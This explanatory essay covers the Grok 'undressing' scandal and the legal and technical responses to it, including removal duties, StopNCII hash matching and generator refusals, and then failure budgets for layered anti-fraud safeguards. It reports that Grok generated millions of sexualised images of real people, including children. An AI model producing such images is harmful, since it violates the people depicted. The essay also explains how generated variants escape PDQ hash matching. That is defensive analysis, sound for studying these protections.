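X's owner, Elon Musk, at first joined in. Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, recounts that Musk had Grok put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and replied "perfect". As reports of pictures of children spread, Musk warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

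X then limited the tool to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it restricted the feature further. X promised that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). About a week later, the separate Grok app reportedly still did it. A European Commission official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*).

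Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another on 26 January, about whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. Neither regulator moved fast enough to help the people in the pictures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case, by then narrowed to X's duties on illegal content, was still open on 14 October with no provisional finding.

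Ofcom's case also doesn't cover making the images. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the relevant offence was not yet in force and was not on the Act's list of priority offences. In the United States, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. People have also sued xAI, Grok's maker, over images of themselves, and xAI sued a user in July 2026.

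### The Take It Down Act

In January the United States already had a federal law against publishing such pictures, but its requirement that platforms remove them had not yet taken effect. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare.

The criminal part applied at once. It has one offence for real images and another for "digital forgeries", meaning images that software made or altered and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making a forgery and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

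The Act uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would therefore probably fall outside the definition, and the people in them would have to rely on X's own rules.

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to run a removal process. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and gives contact details. Within 48 hours the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". This part of the Act treats real and forged images the same, so nobody has to decide whether an image is real. The duty doesn't cover email or companies that only provide internet access.

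The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to remind 15 companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, of the duty, according to Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints, and was still inviting people to use it on 23 September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC lawsuit under the removal duty appears to have become public in the duty's first four months.

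A removal duty deals with one image at a time, which is much slower than Grok generated them. At its January rate, Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours that a platform has to act on a single request.

### Britain's wider duty

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), contains a similar duty with the same time limit. The table compares the American duty with the British one, as described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026).

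| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours after a report |
| Copies | Known identical copies | Content that is the same or "substantially the same" |
| Search engines | Not named in the Act | Under a parallel duty |
| If the platform doubts the report | No liability for removing the image in good faith | No duty if it considers that the image isn't intimate, or that the reporter is neither the person shown nor acting for them |
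| Largest fine | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The British wording on copies is better for victims, because an abuser can easily crop a picture or add a filter so that the copy is no longer identical. The wording probably doesn't cover a new picture that someone generates from the same photograph. Ofcom still has to update its codes of practice for platforms and plans to consult on them by the end of 2026.

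### How StopNCII matches copies

Fingerprinting can stop copies before anyone reports them. The charity SWGfL runs StopNCII.org, a free service for adults that it developed with Meta. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) StopNCII.org's *FAQ* describes how it works:

1. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer, and software on that device computes its hash. The picture never leaves the device.
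2. The victim submits the hash and gets a case number and a PIN, without having to give a name.
3. StopNCII.org sends the hash to the platforms that take part, which compare it with the pictures people upload.
4. If an upload matches, the platform checks it against its own rules and removes or blocks it.

StopNCII.org puts real and AI-made pictures through the same steps. By late 2025 it held hashes for 2 million images from more than 785,000 cases, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The service had 17 partners, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, OnlyFans and X.

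X was therefore already a partner when the Grok requests began. Hash matching couldn't stop those pictures because they didn't exist until Grok posted them, so no victim could have submitted a hash beforehand.

A new variant can also escape PDQ, one of the methods StopNCII.org uses for photographs. PDQ reduces a picture to 256 bits that describe its broad pattern of light and dark, and software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and a common setting treats 31 or fewer as a match. Recompressing a picture changes only a few of these bits, so the copy still matches. If someone asks an image generator for the same woman in another pose, the pattern changes and the new picture probably won't match. She then has to find it, get a copy and submit another hash. Altered videos escape more easily, because StopNCII.org uses a hard hash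 for them, which no longer matches after any change to the file.

A platform could accept more than 31 differing bits to catch more variants, but that might also catch the ordinary, clothed photograph somebody used to make the fake. Hashes from StopNCII.org need particular care because they arrive without the pictures, so the platform can't confirm what a hash represents until something matches it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) therefore recommends more human review when a platform uses unverified hashes or loosens its matching.

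Hash matching only works on platforms that take part, and StopNCII.org doesn't cover encrypted messages. Ofcom is trying to widen coverage. In May, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until the end of the month to have hash matching in place or prove they had something equally effective.

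### The case for ignoring origin

Klyman and DiResta argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) that governments should regulate harms such as non-consensual intimate images and not rely too heavily on watermarks. They pointed out that users could remove the watermark in Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, by disabling one line of code. There was also little evidence that watermarks worked on edits to existing photographs, which is how undressing apps make their pictures. The Grok episode supports a stronger version of this argument, since even a watermark that always worked would not have helped.

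Ignoring origin also avoids disputes that victims could lose. If platforms had to remove only fakes, they would need to decide whether each picture was fake, and a detector that missed 10% of AI images would make them turn away one deepfake victim in ten. If they had to remove only real pictures, an abuser could try to keep a leaked one online by claiming that AI had made it. When the rule ignores origin, a woman whose private photograph has leaked doesn't have to admit that it is real.

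The American criminal offences are less neutral about an image's origin. A publisher might argue that a picture prominently labelled "AI-generated" isn't a digital forgery, since a reasonable person could tell it from a real one. Courts may well reject this argument, but it would be harder to make under a law that covered realistic sexual images of identifiable people, labelled or not.

Origin still matters. Someone who finds a copy on another site may believe the woman posed for it, and a label could correct that. Police also need to know who made an image, and X's own records helped identify some of the people they arrested. These are reasons to keep marking AI images, but they don't justify making removal depend on a mark.

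### Objections to a removal duty

By the time a platform removes a picture, people have already seen it. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, it has had 99.6% of its total views after 48 hours, so a platform that waits until the deadline prevents only 0.4% of them. Removal at that point still cuts off a source of copies and stops people from finding the picture years later. Both laws set 48 hours as a maximum and require platforms to act sooner if they can.

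Published figures on how long removal takes are hard to find. The Leader's *Are you worried someone might share your intimate images online* reports that the Revenge Porn Helpline, which operates StopNCII.org, had removed over 200,000 images by 2024, with a success rate above 90%. At 90%, about 22,000 would have stayed up, and the rate doesn't show how long the successful removals took. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms number each request and share status updates. Platforms that do this could easily publish their median removal time.

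The duty also puts work on victims, who have to search for sexual pictures of themselves and report them to each site. A campaigner in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* described women with post-traumatic stress disorder having to do this, and starting another long investigation when they found something. An authorised person can send the request for the victim, which spares them some of this work. A single hash reaches all of StopNCII.org's partners, and Meta plans to share hashes of images it has already removed, but the victim often still has to find the first copy.

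A false request could also take down lawful material, such as an adult performer's own work or a newsworthy photograph. The American criminal offences have an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duty doesn't. The Act also gives uploaders no right of appeal and sets no penalty for false requests.

The incentives favour removal. If a platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $530, assuming the FTC would pursue the case. Removing the picture costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects it from claims over removals in good faith. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects this to encourage a somewhat aggressive approach to removal.

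The protection applies only when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, and the duty covers only intimate images of identifiable people, which excludes most political speech. Public data on false requests is as scarce as data on removal times, so it is hard to say how often people misuse the process.

The British version handles doubtful reports better, because platforms can refuse them and ministers can require more evidence if people abuse the system. But platforms may turn away genuine victims. A reasonable compromise is to hide a reported picture at once, have a person review it, and restore it if the report was wrong. Hiding a lawful picture for a day usually does less harm than leaving an intimate one up for a day. This compromise protects speech only if the review happens and the uploader can object.

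### Refusing to make the picture

If an image generator refuses a request, there is no picture for a victim to find. Refusals help even when they are imperfect. Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. If a filter had stopped 99% of them, about 30,000 would still have got through, but that number would have been much easier to handle through reporting and matching.

A filter has only a photograph and a request, so it usually can't establish whether the person shown has consented. Refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph avoids this problem, but it also blocks some legitimate uses, such as a swimwear shop editing pictures of its own models. X has promised to refuse only where undressing people is illegal. That is a weaker safeguard, because a user in a country where it is legal can make a picture of someone in another country and post it worldwide.

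Some lawmakers want to make refusal compulsory. Britain has criminalised making or supplying AI tools for creating intimate images. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block that law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers Minnesota's ban far too broad and unconstitutional. Unlike a ban on supplying tools, a removal rule doesn't have to separate undressing apps from ordinary photo editors, because it only has to identify a harmful picture.

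Refusal rules can't cover every model. People who run an open model on their own computers can disable its filters, much as they can disable its watermark, and the makers of undressing apps don't want their apps to refuse. Governments can still act against the sites that host the images. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized several that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers drop a site, or to make internet providers block it. These measures don't stop someone from making a picture at home and sending it to the victim's colleagues over an encrypted app.

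## Setting a failure budget across several safeguards

Hash matching can catch sexual deepfakes that a generator's filter lets through, and a removal desk can deal with those that hash matching misses. A firm that pays suppliers can layer a voice detector, a call-back and a second approver in the same way. Each of these can fail, so the firm needs a failure budget, which sets how many frauds it can accept in a year and how often each safeguard may fail. Payment fraud is a good example because attempts are frequent and losses are easy to count, whereas few people would be willing to name an acceptable number of deepfake victims.

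### Why engineers stack safeguards

Safety engineers generally prefer several imperfect protections to a single one that has to be perfect. The psychologist James Reason compared such protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The protections include a convention for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon signing the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and a final check of the records in the operating room.

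In nuclear power the same idea is called defence in depth. Operators must run the plant reliably and also have monitoring systems and emergency plans for when something fails.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to methods for making AI systems safe and use arithmetic to show its appeal. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets through one danger in a hundred. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time let through one in ten billion if their failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. If the ten always fail together, they let through one in ten, the same as one alone.

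Multiplying failure rates also lets engineers claim a reliability too high to confirm by testing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge aircraft, gives the standard calculation. If two components fail independently, each once in 10,000 trials, both fail together once in 100 million, and engineers can work this out without running 100 million trials.

Real components are often less independent than this calculation requires. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup both shut down because a number was too big for them to handle. Maintenance staff can also introduce the same fault into several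 components, as they did on one Lockheed L-1011 when they refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks.

Engineers try to keep a backup from failing together with the original by building it differently. Downer reports that in experiments, different designs did better than identical copies, but worse than they would have if their failures were fully independent.

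### When an extra layer makes things worse

An added part can also cause damage. Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines each fail on one flight in ten, with one failure in ten ending in an explosion that destroys the plane. The aircraft can fly on one engine. It crashes on about 2.8% of flights with two engines and 3.9% with four, because an explosion is more likely with four engines. Similarly, every extra person who can release a payment is one more person a fraudster can deceive or bribe.

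Extra protection may also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. More guards mean a greater chance that one works for the attackers. Each guard may also be less alert because others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organisation that feels well protected may also take more risks.

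*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers Sagan used to illustrate shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76% and six stop none.

Bunn thought it more likely that each addition would reduce effectiveness by a percentage. With a 15% reduction, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly, while with a 5% reduction it climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn also argued that guards may be more willing to fight when they aren't outnumbered, and that a larger force can work in pairs, so that an insider is never alone. No public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security force and found support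 for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

A second approver who knows that a colleague has already phoned the supplier is in much the same position as the extra guard. The firm has to measure how much the approver relaxes as a result.

### Layers-of-protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a procedure for deciding how much credit each safeguard deserves, called layers-of-protection analysis. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the handbook in 2001. Applied to fraud, the steps are:

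1. Describe one kind of harm and state how many cases a year are tolerable.
2. Estimate how many attempts a year could cause it.
3. For each safeguard, estimate how often it fails when the firm needs it.
4. Leave out any safeguard that isn't independent of the others, or of the event that starts the trouble.
5. Multiply the attempts by the remaining failure rates and compare the result with the tolerable number. If it is too high, add a safeguard or improve one.

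Step 4 needs the most judgement. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes accidents as combinations of rare events that people assumed were independent. Its example is the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated 3,000 people. When one cause can disable several safeguards, the process safety consultancy Primatech advises counting the protection from only one of them, and suggests the one most likely to fail as the cautious choice.

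A safeguard also gets no credit if the event it should stop has already disabled it, as when an operator has to correct their own mistake. By that rule, a firm can't count a call-back that the deceived employee can skip, but it can count one if the payment system holds the money until somebody else has recorded the call. AIChE also expects firms to be able to audit each safeguard, control access to it, and manage changes to it.

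### A worked budget

Suppose a large firm faces 10,000 attempts a year to obtain money by impersonating a manager or supplier on the phone, and it accepts one success. Its voice detector misses 20% of the fakes, its call-back fails 1% of the time, and its second approver fails 5% of the time. If the three fail independently, the firm meets its budget exactly:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

Suppose the approver looks up the supplier's number in the same phone list as the employee who makes the call-back. A fraudster who has altered the list can defeat both checks. The firm then has to replace the 5% with the approver's conditional failure rate, which is how often the approver fails when the call-back has already failed. If that rate is 50%, the firm suffers ten frauds a year. In general, each rate in the product has to be the rate among the fakes that got past every earlier safeguard.

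| Situation | Detector misses | Call-back fails | Approver fails after a failed call-back | Frauds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1 |
| Shared phone list | 20% | 1% | 50% | 10 |
| Shared phone list, better detector | 10% | 1% | 50% | 5 |

Halving the detector's misses cuts the ten frauds only to five. Giving the approver a separate source for the number, such as the signed contract, cuts them to one. Adding a third person who consults the shared list would stop few of the ten.

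Testing the approver separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because an approver who fails 50% of the time after a failed call-back and about 4.5% of the time otherwise still fails 5% of the time overall.

Under its cautious rule, Primatech would count only the approver, at 5%, and predict 100 frauds a year. The rule is sensible when nobody has measured the link between the two checks. Here the prediction is ten times too high, so the firm might spend a lot of money on protection it doesn't need.

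The calculation also assumes that staff call back on every request. If they call back only when the detector raises an alarm, the 2,000 fakes it misses reach the approver without a callback, and the approver passes 100 of them even with a separate phone list.

One fraud a year is an average, so even if every rate is right, the firm will have no frauds in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%.

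### What false alarms cost

The detector also flags genuine callers. If the firm handles a million genuine requests a year and the false-alarm rate is 1%, staff review 10,000 false alarms along with 8,000 true ones, so about 44% of alarms are correct. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take about 1,700 hours a year to review, or roughly one full-time job.

A firm can usually reduce a detector's misses by making it more sensitive, but this also raises false alarms. Suppose that halving the misses doubled the false-alarm rate to 2%. With the shared phone list, the firm would do 10,000 more needless reviews to prevent five frauds, or about 330 hours of work per fraud. That much work is worthwhile to stop a transfer of HK$13 million, the average in the Arup case, but not to stop a typical purchase scam of about £690.

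Calling back takes far more time. At three minutes each, a million requests would take 50,000 hours, so many firms would call back only on risky ones, such as a payment to a new account. The other requests would then need their own failure budget.

A firm with two detectors has to decide whether one alarm is enough. The table assumes that each detector misses 20% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, and that their errors are independent.

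| Rule | Fakes missed, of 10,000 | Genuine requests flagged, of a million |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Flag if either detector fires | 400 | 19,900 |
| Flag only if both fire | 3,600 | 100 |

### Detectors tend to miss the same fakes

Tests of real detectors suggest that their misses are correlated, though some of their false alarms are close to independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports on two text detectors run over 1.77 million human-written English web pages. They had 5,278 false alarms in common, close to the 5,422 that independence predicts. But their misses on AI-written text had a correlation of 0.27 in one test collection and 0.18 in another, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always miss the same items. A correlation of 0.27 between the two voice detectors in the table would raise the number of fakes that escape both from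 400 to about 830.

Results for images are worse. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, made 1,200 synthetic versions of photographs like those submitted in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. The four AI models they tested never flagged a genuine photograph, so all their errors were misses, and these were strongly correlated across models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online. They found that 37% of the images passed as real with at least 18 of the detectors.

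One reason detectors can fail together is that many look for the same traces. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a system that combines five image detectors, three of which rely on fine detail that compression removes. The images it misjudged were significantly more compressed than the ones it got right. Compression from an ordinary upload can therefore weaken three of the five detectors at once, even without an attacker.

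Requiring detectors to agree is a good way to cut false alarms. In tests reported in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), the false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 2% when two detectors had to agree. But the two least similar detectors caught only 15 of 200 AI images when both had to agree. Dissimilar detectors are more useful when an alarm from either one is enough, because each can catch what the other misses.

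A different kind of check can add more than another detector would. Tan and colleagues also showed their images to 136 members of the public, whose errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, but people did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Random guessing would also catch half the fakes, while flagging half the genuine photographs, so a different kind of check should get credit only if it beats guessing. A call-back easily does so because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds.

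### A standard that fixes the numbers

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) address the related problem of how US government agencies should check that people online are who they claim to be. One volume covers opening an account, when a service compares the applicant with an identity document, and another covers logging in. Both limit how often biometric checks, such as face or fingerprint recognition, may go wrong.

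| Error | Limit when opening an account | Limit when logging in |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a stranger to the account holder | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fails to recognise the right person | 1 in 100 | Under 5% (recommended) |
| Accepts a spoof, such as a photo or mask | Under 7% | Under 7% (recommended) |
| Accepts a fake document | 10% | – |
| Rejects a genuine document | 10% | – |

NIST's limit for accepting spoofs is 700 times looser than its limit for accepting strangers. NIST says the match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation, so it doesn't allow a face or fingerprint to be the only proof of identity at login. The user must also have a physical device, such as a registered phone. NIST doesn't allow voice comparison at all.

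NIST also caps the number of tries, since a 1-in-10,000 error rate gives little protection if an attacker can try 10,000 faces. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system can detect spoofs, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 with spoof detection, the system must turn off the biometric check and offer another method if the user has one.

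NIST requires independent laboratories or similar bodies to periodically test the technology used for opening accounts, and services must publish the results. The error rate for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. Staff who compare faces by eye must pass an assessment every year. The Kantara Initiative, an outside body, certifies services against the guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry standard with its own test procedures, now includes tests with deepfake video.

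### Why marking rules have no such limits

The European Code on marking AI content sets no maximum error rates, and detecting AI text differs from verifying a face at login. A login system checks for a particular person's face, can verify which sensor took the picture, and can fall back on another method. A newsroom that receives a text doesn't know which model might have written it or how it has been altered since.

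Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, saw two obstacles to relying on watermark checks. There was no agreed threat model (a description of the attackers and what they can do), and there was no ground truth for calibrating estimates, because nobody knows which texts in circulation were written by AI. They also cited the cybersecurity rule that a defence should never fail silently. A missed watermark breaks this rule, because the result looks the same as for a text that never had one.

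These objections don't rule out limits that apply under stated conditions. NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies only to strangers who make no effort to impersonate anyone, and spoofs have a separate limit. A marking rule could similarly cap the miss rate on unaltered 400-token passages for a fixed false-alarm rate, and do the same for images after a screenshot. A company could measure these rates because it can generate as many samples as it likes and would know they were marked. The newsroom still wouldn't know how much AI text it is missing from all sources, but it would have one of the numbers a budget needs.

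Limits can also change as technology improves. NIST's limit for wrongly matching a stranger at login used to be 1 in 1,000, as Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* notes. But NIST spent almost four years on its 2025 revision, and the previous major one dates from 2017. AI models change much faster, so regulators would have to put any marking limits in a document they can update every few months.

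### Keeping the budget honest

The failure rates in a budget are estimates, and the actual rates change as staff leave, software is updated and fraudsters learn. The most direct check is a planted case, in which the firm's security team makes a fake request without warning anyone. US nuclear plants face mock attacks for the same reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* reports that each plant had one about every eight years before September 2001, and that the regulator has since made them more frequent. Bunn considers the tests enormously valuable but notes that the guards know when one is happening, so the tests are unlikely to reveal shirking. Planted phone calls avoid this problem because staff don't know they are being tested.

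By the rule of three, a firm needs about 300 planted calls without a failure to show that its call-back fails at most 1% of the time, and about 60 to show that its approver fails at most 5% of the time. If one call-back fails during the test, the firm needs about 470 planted calls in total. The firm can't test the whole chain this way, because showing that at most one fake in 10,000 gets through would take 30,000 trials without a failure, three times the number of real attempts in a year.

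The firm therefore has to multiply the safeguards' failure rates, and it should test directly how the failure of one affects the other. It can stage a failed call-back by having a member of the security team answer the phone and confirm a fake request, which then goes to the approver. Ten such cases are enough to detect a serious problem. An approver who fails half the time will fail at least three of the ten in about 95% of tests, while one who fails 5% of the time will do so in about 1%.

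Planted cases cover only the tricks that the security team thinks of, so the firm also has to audit real requests that raised no alarm. Later safeguards already do much of this if staff keep records. Every fake that a call-back exposes is a detector miss, and at a 1% failure rate the call-back exposes 1,980 of the 2,000 misses. No safeguard comes after the approver, so the firm has to confirm some completed payments with the suppliers who should have received them. It makes more sense to concentrate on large sums and new accounts than to sample at random, because a random sample would almost never find a fraud that occurs once in a million payments.

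Auditing one detector with another undercounts missed fakes when the two tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 1,000 fakes and each of two detectors catches 800. The firm can estimate the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number that both caught. If the detectors' misses are independent, both catch 640 and the estimate is correct at 1,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.27, both catch 683 and the estimate falls to 937. The detectors have caught 917 different fakes between them, so the firm would conclude that 20 escaped both, when 83 did. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* probably underestimates the amount of AI text on the web for a similar reason.

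A firm should also decide in advance what happens when it has used up its failure budget, because there is always pressure to call a fraud a one-off. NIST's cap on login attempts works this way, since the system turns off the biometric check automatically. The firm could base its trigger on the number of frauds. If the true average is one a year, four or more occur in only about 2% of years. If the average is ten, they occur in about 99%. A fourth fraud is therefore strong evidence that the firm's assumed rates are wrong, and the firm could commit to suspending payments to new accounts requested by phone until it has retested every safeguard. A second fraud should prompt only a review, because two or more occur in about a quarter of years even when everything is working. Failures in planted tests give an earlier warning, before the firm has lost any money.

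### Attackers who choose the weakest path

All of these rates are averages, but fraudsters don't attack at random. Suppose staff always make the call-back except on the two or three days a year when the finance chief is travelling, so it fails 1% of the time. Planted calls on random days would confirm the 1%, but a fraudster who waits until the chief is travelling faces no call-back. If all 10,000 attempts came when the chief was away, about 100 would succeed, even with the detector and approver working as usual.

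Fraudsters can also choose the image generator whose fakes are hardest to detect. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the four AI models caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from one Google image generator. An insurer that planned for the average detection rate across all six generators would miss far more fakes than expected once dishonest claimants learned to use that one.

Attackers can also switch routes. Suppose the firm faces 9,900 attempts a year by phone, where one in 10,000 succeeds, and 100 by email, where it makes no call-back and 5% succeed. It suffers about six frauds a year, five of them by email. If half the phone attackers notice that email works better and switch to it, the firm suffers about 250 frauds a year, even though none of its safeguards has got worse.

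Nuclear planners deal with this by setting a "design basis threat", a stated number of attackers with stated capabilities that the site must be able to defeat. For the firm, the threat might be a fraudster who has cloned the finance chief's voice, knows the payment procedures and has altered one internal record. The budget would then use each safeguard's failure rate against that person. Bunn calls setting the threat a political process, because it balances the cost of security against the risk that society will accept. The firm makes a similar choice when it decides whether to plan for a dishonest employee.

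Bunn also recommends mock attackers because real ones may think of strategies the designers didn't. The firm should let its security team choose its own route in some of the planted tests and report those results separately from the random ones. In the email example, the team would quickly find the unprotected route. Extending the call-back to emailed requests would cut the 250 frauds to about three, while a perfect voice detector would prevent almost none.
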